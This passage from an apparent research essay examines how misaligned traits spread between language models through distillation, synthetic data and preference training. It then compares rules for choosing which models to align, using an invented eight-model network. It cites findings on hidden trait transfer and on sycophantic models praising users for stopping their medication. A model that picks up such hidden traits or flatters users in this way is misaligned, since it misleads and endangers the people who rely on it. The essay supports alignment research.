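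The researchers tested whether the shortage of data was enough to explain this by training students on only 444 examples from a successful teacher. These students mentioned owls in 3.9 per cent of their answers, compared with 36.7 per cent for a student trained on all of that teacher's examples and 2.5 per cent for the original model. These figures come from a different set of questions, so they are not comparable with those above. A shortage of data can therefore be enough to stop a trait from being passed on.

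*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* proposes that a small dataset gives a distorted picture of the change that produced the trait, because each answer is a random sample. New examples average out the distortion, but further training on the same examples does not.

The amount of data is not the only thing that matters, though. One teacher with a larger LoRA adapter wrote about owls in most of its number answers, and the filter removed those, leaving 4,467 examples. A student trained on them mentioned owls in one of 60 answers, compared with 15 per cent of answers from students trained on the same number of examples from an ordinary teacher. A teacher whose trait appears too openly in its answers may therefore pass on less of it through a filter. This offers limited protection in practice, because a developer who loses many examples to a filter can generate more.

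The design also made the trait more likely to survive. Vo and colleagues fixed the seed of one lineage in advance but chose the other two because most of their teachers' answers passed the filter. The three lineages show how slowly a trait can fade once it has reached the first student, but not how often it reaches that student. All the models shared the same base and used LoRA, which makes hidden transfer easier, and the trait was a harmless preference. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear or level off.

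### When a trait fades, persists or grows

Text that openly displays a trait can preserve it better than numbers do. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and a habit of giving harmful advice. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each model's answers to everyday requests for advice, then repeated the process. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

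With enough examples, distillation was roughly idempotent, meaning that repeating it caused little further change. A trait could persist for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger. With fewer examples, traits usually faded.

Traits rarely grew stronger over successive rounds. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if its score was at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth round or later, which happened in only 12 of 270 runs in which models wrote free-form documents. In the experiments with chat answers, small changes could reverse the outcome. A superstitious belief in luck grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but almost disappeared within six rounds when the first model had learned it from 26.

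The researchers also repeated chat experiments in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that kept the original first model, but in only one of 170 runs that retrained the first model too.

When a trait did grow, the model's writing usually got worse. The superstitious model ended up writing little except emojis, which any developer would notice. Sycophancy was more worrying, because some models remained fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

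Traits grew much more readily under direct preference optimization (DPO). Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained the same model to favour its own latest answers over the original model's. Superstition and a mystical tone grew under a wide range of settings, and the text stayed fairly coherent, though the sentences became much shorter. Starting each round from the original weights almost always prevented the growth.

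Continued training alone does not seem to cause the growth, because a model that kept training on its own documents without the preference comparison showed none. Each round of DPO moves the model further from the original, and continuing from the latest weights preserves all the earlier changes.

These results suggest that in ordinary distillation, a trait will rarely be stronger in a distant descendant than in the model that introduced it. But when a company repeatedly updates one model on user preferences, a little sycophancy left after alignment could grow back if users reward it, even without a bad teacher. Such a model needs testing after every update, even if it was aligned early.

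### Data and models that contaminate each other

Models can also influence one another through text that many developers share. In Wang's epidemic model of this spread, AI models and bodies of text (corpora) contaminate each other. A corpus recovers when somebody detects and removes the synthetic text, and a model recovers when its developer retrains it on clean data. New corpora and models also replace old ones.

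Write β for the rate of contamination, γ for the rate of recovery and μ for the rate of turnover, with D for data and M for models. Then

R0 = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] ).

Wang's baseline scenario uses these monthly rates:

| | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination (β) | 0.216 | 0.340 |
| Recovery (γ) | 0.099 | 0.060 |
| Turnover (μ) | 0.020 | 0.030 |

The two sums in the denominator are 0.119 and 0.090, so

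R0 = √( 0.216 × 0.340 / (0.119 × 0.090) ) = √6.86 ≈ 2.62.

The square root is there because a full cycle of contamination takes two steps, from models to data and back. The scenario has 250 corpora and 100 models. Early on, one contaminated model contaminates an average of 6 corpora before its developer retrains or retires it, and one contaminated corpus contaminates about 1.14 models. Contamination therefore grows by a factor of 6 × 1.14, or about 6.86, over the full cycle, and by the square root of that, 2.62, per step.

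Wang varied all six rates within assumed ranges to find out which had the most influence on R0. Detecting and removing contaminated data had the most, with an index of 0.32. The contamination of data and the retraining of models followed at about 0.28 each. The contamination of models had an index of 0.20, and turnover had little influence.

This ranking is a weak argument for cleaning data before treating models. The formula is symmetric in the two populations, so the ranking depends on the input values. Wang varied detection from 0.02 to 0.25 a month but retraining only from 0.02 to 0.20, and a rate with a wider range tends to have more influence on the result.

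Doubling the detection rate from its baseline lowers R0 to 1.93, while doubling the retraining rate lowers it to 2.03. But adding 0.05 per month to the baseline retraining rate lowers R0 to 2.10, compared with 2.20 for the same increase in detection. The better choice depends on how much money or effort each improvement takes, which the model does not include.

The rates are illustrative. The detection rate, for example, is the accuracy of current detectors (about 85 per cent) multiplied by a rough guess at the share of platforms that use them (12 per cent). The equations also fit poorly when some models carry far more traffic than others (R² = 0.29), which is another reason not to rely on the results for a network with a few dominant teachers.

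Wang considered limiting the output of the busiest models. At best, this lowered R0 to 1.015, slightly too high to stop the spread. However, the equations represent the limit only as a cut in an average rate.

Cleaning data would also work differently for harmful traits, because a detector of synthetic text would remove the answers of aligned and misaligned models alike. But as in Wang's model, text can remain in circulation after the model that wrote it is treated. If a company aligns a teacher but developers keep using a dataset from the teacher's earlier version, their students still learn from that version. Replacing the dataset may then do more good than aligning the teacher.

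### The share of synthetic text and the number of sources

Wang also experimented with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The first generation was trained on 2,000 real Wikipedia passages. For each later generation, Wang mixed text from the previous model with fresh real passages and fine-tuned a new copy of GPT-2 on the mixture. A second series used 1,500 passages of Shakespeare. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and the table gives it after seven such rounds. All the chains began with a perplexity of about 33.5.

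| Synthetic share of the training text | Wikipedia | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| 25% | 34.4 | – |
| 50% | 35.9 | 37.6 |
| 75% | 38.6 | – |
| 100% | 126.9 | 220.8 |

Quality declined steadily as the synthetic share rose, but it collapsed only when no real text remained. In that case, the model's text also became more repetitive.

The number of sources made little difference. Wang compared a model that trained only on its own text with groups of three and five models that pooled theirs, keeping the total amount of text the same. After seven rounds on purely synthetic data, perplexity was 87.6 points above the control for the single model and 85.6 points above it for both groups, a difference that could be due to chance. When half the text was real, Wang detected no difference between one source and five.

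These experiments measured text quality, not alignment. Fluent text can still carry a harmful trait, as the sycophantic models of Roe and colleagues show. The test of multiple sources was also mild, because every source was a copy of GPT-2. Teachers from different model families might have made more difference.

Some evidence suggests that dilution also weakens traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* took 10,000 number lists from an animal-loving teacher and replaced some of them with random numbers or with lists from an unbiased teacher. The student's preference for the animal grew with the share of lists that came from the animal-loving teacher. The experiment covers only one training step, but it suggests that a link's effect depends on how much of the student's data it supplies.

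### Networks of models that keep retraining

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) develops a theory for networks in which models have different teachers and use different amounts of their teachers' output. Each node is a model that its developer retrains every round, much like a company's model line. It learns from its own real data and from its teachers' outputs from the previous round.

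In model i's data mixture, λᵢ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, so λᵢ = 1 means equal amounts. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of that synthetic data that comes from model j, and model i's shares add up to 1. A model may be one of its own teachers.

The first part of the theory concerns stability. Suppose the network has reached a fixed point, where further rounds change nothing, and then one model changes slightly. Retraining model i can magnify a change in the text it receives by up to a factor bᵢ, which increases with λᵢ and is smaller when the model's real data determine its weights more firmly. A small change in model j can change model i by at most about bᵢwᵢⱼ times as much in the next round.

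These products form a matrix **B**, and the entries of **B**ᵗ bound the effect of the original change after t rounds. The effect shrinks toward zero if the spectral radius of **B**, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1.

Loops matter because a change can go round them repeatedly. If two models train only on each other's outputs and have factors of 1.5 and 0.5, each trip round the loop multiplies a change by at most 0.75, so it shrinks. With factors of 1.5 and 0.8, the limit is 1.2, and the theory no longer guarantees stability. The guarantee fails if the product of bᵢwᵢⱼ around any loop is 1 or more, however stable the rest of the network is. Fixed versions form no loops, so a change among them can only pass downstream and eventually stops.

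A network that fails this test may still be stable. Wei and colleagues checked the theory on a simple system of four nodes, one of which was more sensitive than the others. When each node learned only from itself, the system was stable while synthetic data made up less than 56 per cent of the mixture. When all four learned from one another, the test still guaranteed stability only up to 56 per cent, but the true limit was 83 per cent. The limit rose because connecting the sensitive node to the others weakened its loop with itself.

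A network can become stable with a harmful trait in every model, and the effect of slightly aligning one of them would then fade. A lasting improvement has to change what keeps supplying the trait, such as a model's own data or training objective, rather than just its weights at one moment.

### Averaging in place of infection

The second part of the theory describes where a stable network settles. Let fᵢ be some average feature of model i's outputs, and dᵢ the same feature of its real data. If each model reproduces its training mixture accurately, then

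fᵢ = (dᵢ + λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼfⱼ) / (1 + λᵢ).

Each model ends up at a weighted average of its own data and its teachers' outputs. Because the teachers' outputs depend on their own teachers, the equations have to be solved together. In matrix form, the solution is

**f** = (**I** + **Λ**(**I** − **W**))⁻¹ **d**,

where **W** holds the shares, **Λ** has the values of λᵢ on its diagonal and **I** is the identity matrix.

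Suppose two models have real data with values of 1 and −1, and each trains on equal amounts of its own real data and the other's outputs. The equations become f₁ = (1 + f₂)/2 and f₂ = (−1 + f₁)/2, and the solution is f₁ = 1/3 and f₂ = −1/3. The models end up closer together but not identical, because each still trains on different real data.

If traits behave like this, distillation differs from infection because having more teachers doesn't increase how much of a harmful trait a student acquires on average. Suppose one person in ten has a disease, and each infected contact passes it on half the time. A person with one randomly chosen contact has a 5 per cent chance of catching it, while a person with ten has about a 40 per cent chance. If one teacher in ten has a harmful trait, then under averaging, a student that takes half its data from teachers acquires 5 per cent of the full trait on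 average whether it has one teacher or ten, though an extreme result is less likely with ten.

A model with many teachers is not necessarily at greater risk, because a single teacher that supplies most of a student's data can matter more than nine that supply the rest. Deciding which models to align first by counting their links can therefore give the wrong order.

Averaging only approximates how traits pass to a student, however. A student may take on much less or much more of a trait than its share of the data would suggest, depending on the student's base model and how strong the trait is in the teacher. Vo and colleagues found that a hidden trait hardly passed when there were too few examples, so splitting a dataset among many teachers might remove a trait that averaging would only weaken.

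Traits can also interfere with one another. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers told teachers to love two colours at once and trained a student on each teacher's number lists. The students did not always acquire both preferences, and the results varied more for pairs of colours whose prompts had opposite effects inside the model. If this also applies to alignment, a student with one aligned and one harmful teacher may not end up halfway between them.

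Wei and colleagues tested their theory with four models that generate small images, not language models. When all four had the same real data, more synthetic data made the images worse in every network they tried. In a second test, one model had all ten classes of image and the other three had two or three each. Their outputs generally became more alike as the synthetic share rose, and this happened faster in more strongly connected networks. The exception was a set of isolated models, whose outputs differed partly because the quality of their images had broken down.

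### Shared teachers and shared flaws

This convergence supports an objection to relying on a few carefully aligned teachers. If most developers use the same teacher, their models will become more alike, and an unnoticed flaw in the teacher could spread to all of them.

Wei and colleagues derived a limit on the diversity between models in networks where influence runs equally in both directions. If every model has the same λ, the variance between models is at most 1/(1 + λμ₂)² of the variance in their real data. μ₂ measures how well connected the network is, and it is small if the network consists of groups with only weak links between them. In the example with two models, λ is 1 and μ₂ is 2, so the variance falls to a ninth. Groups that rarely exchange data can stay different for much longer. Most distillation links run one way, so this exact formula does not apply to them, but a popular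 teacher can similarly reduce diversity.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what diversity is meant to protect against. Suppose there are 100 students and ten possible teachers, and each teacher has an independent 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that passes to all its students. If every student learns from the same teacher, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 acquire the flaw. If each teacher has ten students, the average number of affected students is still ten, but the chance that all 100 are affected is almost zero.

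The second arrangement is clearly better if every model failing at once would be much worse than the same number of failures spread out. That could be true when developers use one model to check another, since two models with the same flaw may both overlook it. Comparing models with different teachers can also help developers notice a flaw.

Sharing one teacher also has an advantage, because developers can examine one teacher more thoroughly than ten. If careful work cuts the chance of a flaw in the shared teacher from 10 to 2 per cent, the average number of affected students falls from ten to two in every 100. There is still a 2 per cent chance that all of them fail, and whether that is acceptable depends on the flaw.

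The number of teachers can exaggerate their diversity. For example, three of the known teachers of Nemotron 3 Super started from Qwen weights, so a flaw in those weights could affect all three. Some sharing can also be useful. Vu and colleagues found that models that learn from one another can pick up concepts missing from their own data.

The objection is strongest against persuading more developers to use a single approved teacher. It is much weaker against aligning teachers that are already popular, because their students will share the teachers' flaws anyway. Aligning these teachers removes a known flaw without necessarily adding links to the network.

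### Alignment in a branching, mixed network

Nobody seems to have followed an alignment trait, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding deception, through a network of language models that branches and mixes. Vo and colleagues followed a harmless preference through single chains of models. Wei and colleagues studied mixing in larger networks, but they used image models and didn't follow an alignment trait.

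*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) examines how well models match human preferences when they train on each other's outputs. In its theory, people select the outputs they like best for the next round of training. Stronger selection did not always bring a model closer to those preferences, because the other model's outputs also affected the result. The study covers only two interacting models, and its experiments also used images.

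The missing evidence matters most where paths split and meet again, as when a harmful model teaches two others and a fourth model learns from both. Vo and colleagues raise three possibilities: a hidden trait could become too diluted to pass on, the sources could interfere with each other, or they could reinforce each other. If dilution is usual, aligning either intermediate model might be enough to protect the fourth. If the sources reinforce each other, protecting it may require aligning both intermediate models, or the model that taught them.

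An experiment with these four models could distinguish between the possibilities. Researchers would align the first model, then each intermediate model separately, then both intermediate models together, retraining everything downstream each time. If all four models shared the same base, researchers could measure the trait in every model's behaviour and activations, as Vo and colleagues did. Adding an equally popular but harmless teacher would show how much of the effect came from dilution. Using models from different families would be closer to real distillation networks, but would make the internal measurements harder to compare.

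## The targeting rules compared on a small worked network

The network below has eight models, few enough to work out by hand what each targeting rule would achieve. The network and its transfer shares, trait levels, user numbers and costs are invented for illustration and are not estimates for real models.

| Teacher | Students, with transfer shares |
|---|---|
| A | C 0.5, D 0.5, H 0.2 |
| B | C 0.2, H 0.2 |
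| C | E 0.6, F 0.6, G 0.6, H 0.2 |
| D | H 0.2 |

A and B have no teachers, and E, F, G and H have no students. C could be a popular distilled model that three smaller models learn from, and H could be a model whose developers mix data from many sources. Each letter stands for a fixed version of a model, so the network has no loops.

In this example, a student's trait level is the level that arises in the student itself, plus each teacher's level multiplied by the transfer share of the link. If A has the trait at level 1 and B at level 0.5, C acquires 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 from them.

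### Calculating reach

A model's reach is the total change across the network caused by one unit of change in its trait, the model itself included. The model contributes 1, and each student passes on its share of the change through its own reach:

rᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ sᵢⱼrⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the transfer share from model i to student j. The calculation starts with the models that have no students and works back towards the sources:

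- E, F, G and H each have a reach of 1.
- D has 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2.
- C has 1 + 3 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.0.
- B has 1 + 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.
- A has 1 + 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.3.

A has fewer students than C but a longer reach, because C is one of its students.

Economists use the same recursion to study how people influence one another. *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (Golub, 2018) describes a person's importance as a base value plus a weighted sum of the importance of the people they influence. Another way to calculate importance is to follow every path out of a model, multiply the shares along each path, and add the results. From A, the direct path to H contributes 0.2 and the paths through C and D contribute 0.1 each, so one unit of change in A changes H by 0.4.

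### What aligning one model removes

Suppose that aligning a model brings its trait level to zero and keeps it there, and that its students train afterwards. If the model's level was xᵢ, the total across the network falls by

benefit = xᵢ × rᵢ.

The model itself loses xᵢ, each student loses its share of that, and so on down the network.

Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for network aggregative games*, derived a matching result for rumours. They asked whose opinion an authority should hold fixed to limit a rumour's spread when it might start with anyone. In a one-way network without loops, the best choice is the person with the largest product of total incoming path weight and total outgoing path weight. If their opinion were not fixed, the incoming paths would determine how much of the rumour they picked up, and the outgoing paths how much they passed on.

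If a developer can raise any one model's level of a good trait by the same amount, the benefit is proportional to that model's reach, which depends only on its outgoing paths. A is therefore the best choice whatever the models' current levels.

If the network contains a loop, the recursion has no end to start from, so the equations for the lines in the loop must be solved together. Suppose two companies' model lines, P and Q, each pass half their level to the other, and one unit of the trait arises in P. Solving the two equations gives each line a reach of 2. P settles at a level of 4/3 and Q at 2/3, for a total of 2. P's level times its reach is 8/3, which is more than the whole network contains, because part of P's level is its own trait coming back from Q.

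Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) give the correction in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*. They looked for the person whose removal would most reduce total activity in a group whose members encourage one another. Their formula divides by the total weight of the paths from a node back to itself, counting the node itself as 1. For P this total is 4/3, and dividing by it reduces the benefit to the correct value of 2.

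Even the corrected formula fails if feedback is too strong. With shares of 1.2 from P to Q and 1 from Q to P, the equations give P a reach of −11, which is meaningless because the trait would grow on every trip round the loop. Shares above 1 are possible, as some estimates from Tang and Yen's experiment were that high.

### The rules applied

The table shows each model's score on the measures the targeting rules use. The second-to-last column gives the chance of selecting the model by picking a student at random and then picking one of that student's teachers at random.

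| Model | Students | Total degree | Betweenness | Named as a teacher | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 29% | 3.3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12.5% | 1.8 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 6 | 54% | 3.0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4% | 1.2 |
| E, F and G (each) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| H | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |

All the rules rank C first, but they differ on the second target. Total degree gives H, which has four teachers and no students to pass a trait on to. Out-degree gives A. Betweenness gives no second target, because C is the only model on a shortest path between two others. D connects A to H, but A also teaches H directly, so the path through D is not the shortest.

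Of the six students, E, F and G can name only C, and H names C a quarter of the time, so C's figure in the nomination column is (3 + 0.25)/6, or about 54 per cent. Picking a random teacher and then one of its students works much worse, since it selects H 52 per cent of the time and C only 21 per cent.

The number of students a model has is a good approximation to its reach when little of a trait passes along each link. If every share in the network had the same value s, the reach of C would be 1 + 4s and the reach of A would be 1 + 3s + 5s². C would have the greater reach when s is below 0.2, and A would when s is above 0.2.

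The same thing happens in a network with two-way links. Ballester and colleagues analysed a network identical to the one in which Ana connects two groups of five people. When each link passed on a tenth of a person's activity, removing one of Ana's contacts, each of whom has five links, reduced total activity most (by 3.28, against 2.92 for Ana). When each link passed on a fifth, removing Ana reduced it slightly more (by 41.67, against 40.33). So neither degree nor betweenness is the right rule for that network at every strength of transmission.

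### Where the trait starts

The benefit of aligning a model also depends on its current level, which none of the rules accounts for. The next table gives the benefit of aligning each model for four origins of the trait.

| Origin of the trait | A | B | C | D | E, F or G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at level 1 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B, at level 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
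| C, at level 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Every model, 0.1 each | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the trait starts in A alone, aligning A removes all of it. Aligning C removes less than half, because C has only half of A's level and A still affects D and H. If the trait starts in C, aligning A removes none of it, regardless of A's reach. When a trait has a single origin and the students have not yet trained, no target is better than the origin.

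The last row might describe a trait that can arise in any model, for instance through flaws in each developer's own training. C then has 0.1 that arises in C itself, plus 0.05 from A and 0.02 from B, for a total of 0.17. Multiplying this by C's reach of 3.0 gives 0.51, well above the figure for A. The usual rules therefore give the best target here, because C both learns from others and teaches others.

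Aligning a teacher of a randomly chosen student works reasonably well without a map of the network. On average, it removes 0.40 when every model contributes 0.1, compared with 0.25 for aligning a random model. When the trait starts in A, the averages are 1.8 and 0.84.

A developer who is unsure of the origin can compare expected levels. Suppose the trait started at level 1 in either A or C, with probability p that it was A. Aligning A removes 3.3p on average, and aligning C removes 1.5p + 3.0(1 − p), so A is the better target only if p is above 0.625. Testing may settle the choice more directly, because the formula uses only each model's level. If tests can miss the trait, though, the developer may have only a guess about its origin to go on.

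The timing of training can reverse the order. Suppose the trait started in A. C and D have already learned from A and nobody will retrain them, but E, F, G and H have not been trained yet. Aligning A now removes 1.2, which is its own level of 1 plus the 0.2 it would have passed directly to H. Aligning C still removes 1.5.

### Different links for different traits

The shares above might suit a trait that shows in ordinary text. Hidden traits pass much more easily between models with the same base, so suppose that only C and its students E, F and G share a base, and that the trait passes through no other links. The reach of C is then 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, while A, B and D drop to 1. A had the longest reach in the network and now has among the shortest, although its students are the same. If every model contributes 0.1, aligning C removes 0.28, aligning E, F or G removes 0.16, and aligning any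 other model removes 0.1.

Zero is too low for most real links. The students in Tang and Yen's experiment picked up dispositions from teachers with other base models, though very unevenly. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, also found some transfer of hidden traits between families, after subtracting the effect of data from a similar teacher without the trait. But if we weaken all the links outside the group that shares a base by the same factor, C already overtakes A in reach once they fall below about 87 per cent of their original strength. A and C are so close that fairly small errors in the estimated shares can change which has the longer reach.

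A share also depends on how much data the student receives. Dong and colleagues trained students on number lists from a teacher with an evil system prompt and tested them on 300 prompts:

| Training examples | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% |

The effect above the control was 3.6 times as large with 40,000 examples as with 10,000. A developer who measured the share in a small pilot would therefore greatly underestimate it for the full dataset. In a related test on preferences, the gain came from new examples rather than repeated ones, as Feng and colleagues also found.

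The example also assumes that a student's level is proportional to its teacher's. There is evidence that stronger traits at least transfer more. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined 102 teachers with a preference for dogs, all built from the small model Pythia-160M, and reports a rank correlation of 0.859 between the strength of a teacher's preference and the amount its student acquired. A rank correlation shows that the two tend to rise together, not that they are proportional. Teachers that wrote shorter number lists also passed on more (−0.875), so strength may not have been the only cause. König and colleagues' results suggest that the share of a trait that passes to the student can rise with the teacher's level, which would make strongly affected teachers more urgent to align than the example implies.

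One number per link may not describe the right trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured how training on one teacher's data changed a student's preference for each of 30 related answers, such as colours or animals. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. A teacher told to love emerald, for example, could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Dong and colleagues saw similar substitutions, such as lions for tigers, but these became less common with more data. A developer who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore set a link's share too low. A fuller calculation would give each link a table of shares, one for each pairing of a teacher trait with a student trait.

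Traits might also switch on at a threshold instead of adding up. Suppose A and B both have the trait, and a student acquires it fully if the shares from its affected teachers total at least 0.6, and otherwise not at all. C acquires it, with 0.5 from A and 0.2 from B. E, F and G then acquire it too, as does H, with 0.2 from each of A, B and C. D stays free of it. Aligning B leaves C with only 0.5, so C and its four students stay free of the trait. Counting B itself, this protects six models, as many as aligning A and one more than aligning C.

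Under the additive rule, with A and B both at level 1, aligning B would have removed the least of the three choices, 1.8 compared with 3.3 for A and 2.1 for C. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) describes how, when people switch between two actions at a threshold, someone who looks peripheral can be the most important person to remove if the removal sets off a cascade. Which rule better describes traits in language models may well differ from trait to trait.

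### Choosing two targets

The benefit of aligning two models can be less than the sum of their individual benefits. When the trait comes only from A, aligning A removes 3.3 and aligning C removes 1.5, but aligning both removes only 3.3, because C has nothing left to pass on once A is aligned. If C is aligned first, that removes 1.5, and aligning A then removes the remaining 1.8.

Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Influence and Connectivity in Networks*, derive a general formula for removing a group of nodes. For two models without loops, where i is upstream of j, it becomes

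benefit of both = xᵢrᵢ + xⱼrⱼ − xᵢmᵢⱼrⱼ,

where mᵢⱼ is the total weight of the paths from i to j. The last term is the part of the trait that passes through both models, which the first two terms count twice. If every model contributes 0.1, aligning A and C together removes 0.33 + 0.51 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 3.0 = 0.69.

Because of this overlap, the benefits should be recalculated before the second target is chosen. With 0.1 arising in every model, D and B are tied for the smallest individual benefit, at 0.18. Aligning C first cuts A's benefit from 0.33 to 0.18 and H's from 0.20 to 0.17. D's benefit stays at 0.18 because D neither teaches C nor learns from it, so D moves from joint last to joint second with A.

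Additive benefits can overlap but never reinforce one another, so the greedy method is still guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible result, though it can miss the best pair. In the network with Ana, when each link passes on a fifth, the greedy method removes Ana and then one of her contacts. Ballester and colleagues found that removing one contact from each group is better. By their formula, total activity starts at about 92 and falls to 35 with the greedy pair removed, or to about 24 with the better pair removed. Most of the activity comes from feedback inside the two groups, and removing the better pair weakens both groups, whereas removing the greedy pair leaves one intact.

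### Weighting by users

So far, one unit of a harmful trait has counted equally in every model. A model that millions of people use can do more harm than one that its developers only use to write training data. To reflect this, replace the 1 in each reach with the model's number of users, uᵢ:

rᵢ = uᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼrⱼ.

Golub's version of the recursion already allows each node to have its own base value. The benefit of aligning a model is still its level times its reach, but this benefit is now measured in users multiplied by trait level.

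Suppose H has 20 million users, each of the other models has 1 million, and 0.1 of the trait arises in every model. H has a reach of 20 and a trait level of 0.204, so aligning it removes 4.08. C now has a reach of 6.8, much of it through H, but aligning C removes only 1.16. H therefore comes first, but a rule based on out-degree or betweenness would never choose it because it has no students. In this example, H ranks above C when it has more than 2.8 times as many users as each of the other models.

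Where a trait starts can still matter more than how many users a model has. If the trait starts in A alone at level 1, aligning A removes 10.9, compared with 8.0 for H and 3.4 for C. User counts are also only a rough measure of possible harm. A model whose few hundred users rely on it for medical or security decisions might deserve more weight than its count suggests.

### Adding the cost of alignment

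Models also differ in how much work they take to align. Dividing the benefit of aligning each model by the work required shows where a week of work achieves most. The next table uses the user numbers above, with 0.1 of the trait arising in every model, and invented figures for the work required.

| Model | Benefit | Cost in weeks | Benefit per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.09 | 2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.64 | 2 | 0.32 |
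| C | 1.16 | 1 | 1.16 |
| D | 0.75 | 2 | 0.38 |
| E, F or G | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| H | 4.08 | 6 | 0.68 |

C ranks first again because H takes six times as long to align but brings only about three and a half times the benefit. If a model's owner refuses to cooperate, setting its alignment time to infinity removes it from the list of targets but leaves it in the network as a source of the trait.

A natural plan is to keep choosing the model with the highest added benefit per week until time runs out. *Earned Benefit Maximization in Social Networks Under Budget Constraint* (2020) studies a similar problem, in which people in a social network differ in the cost of recruiting them and the benefit of reaching them.

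This plan can work badly when the budget is fixed. If the team has six weeks and starts with C, it has five weeks left, which is too few for H. The best it can then do is align A, D and one of the small models, for a total benefit of about 2.5. Aligning H alone would have taken the same six weeks and given a benefit of 4.08.

Feldman and Nutov (2020), in *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization*, explain that the plan has no fixed guarantee because early choices that each take a small share of the budget can leave too little for a single item that holds most of the value. A simple remedy is to compare the result with the best single item that fits the budget and take whichever is better. When benefits can overlap but not reinforce one another, this always achieves at least 42.7 per cent of the best possible result. In the example it picks H, the best choice for six weeks.

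With a seventh week, the original plan works without the remedy. The team aligns C and then H, removing 4.56 in total. With eight models, a developer could also check all 256 possible sets of targets, but the number of sets doubles with each added model.
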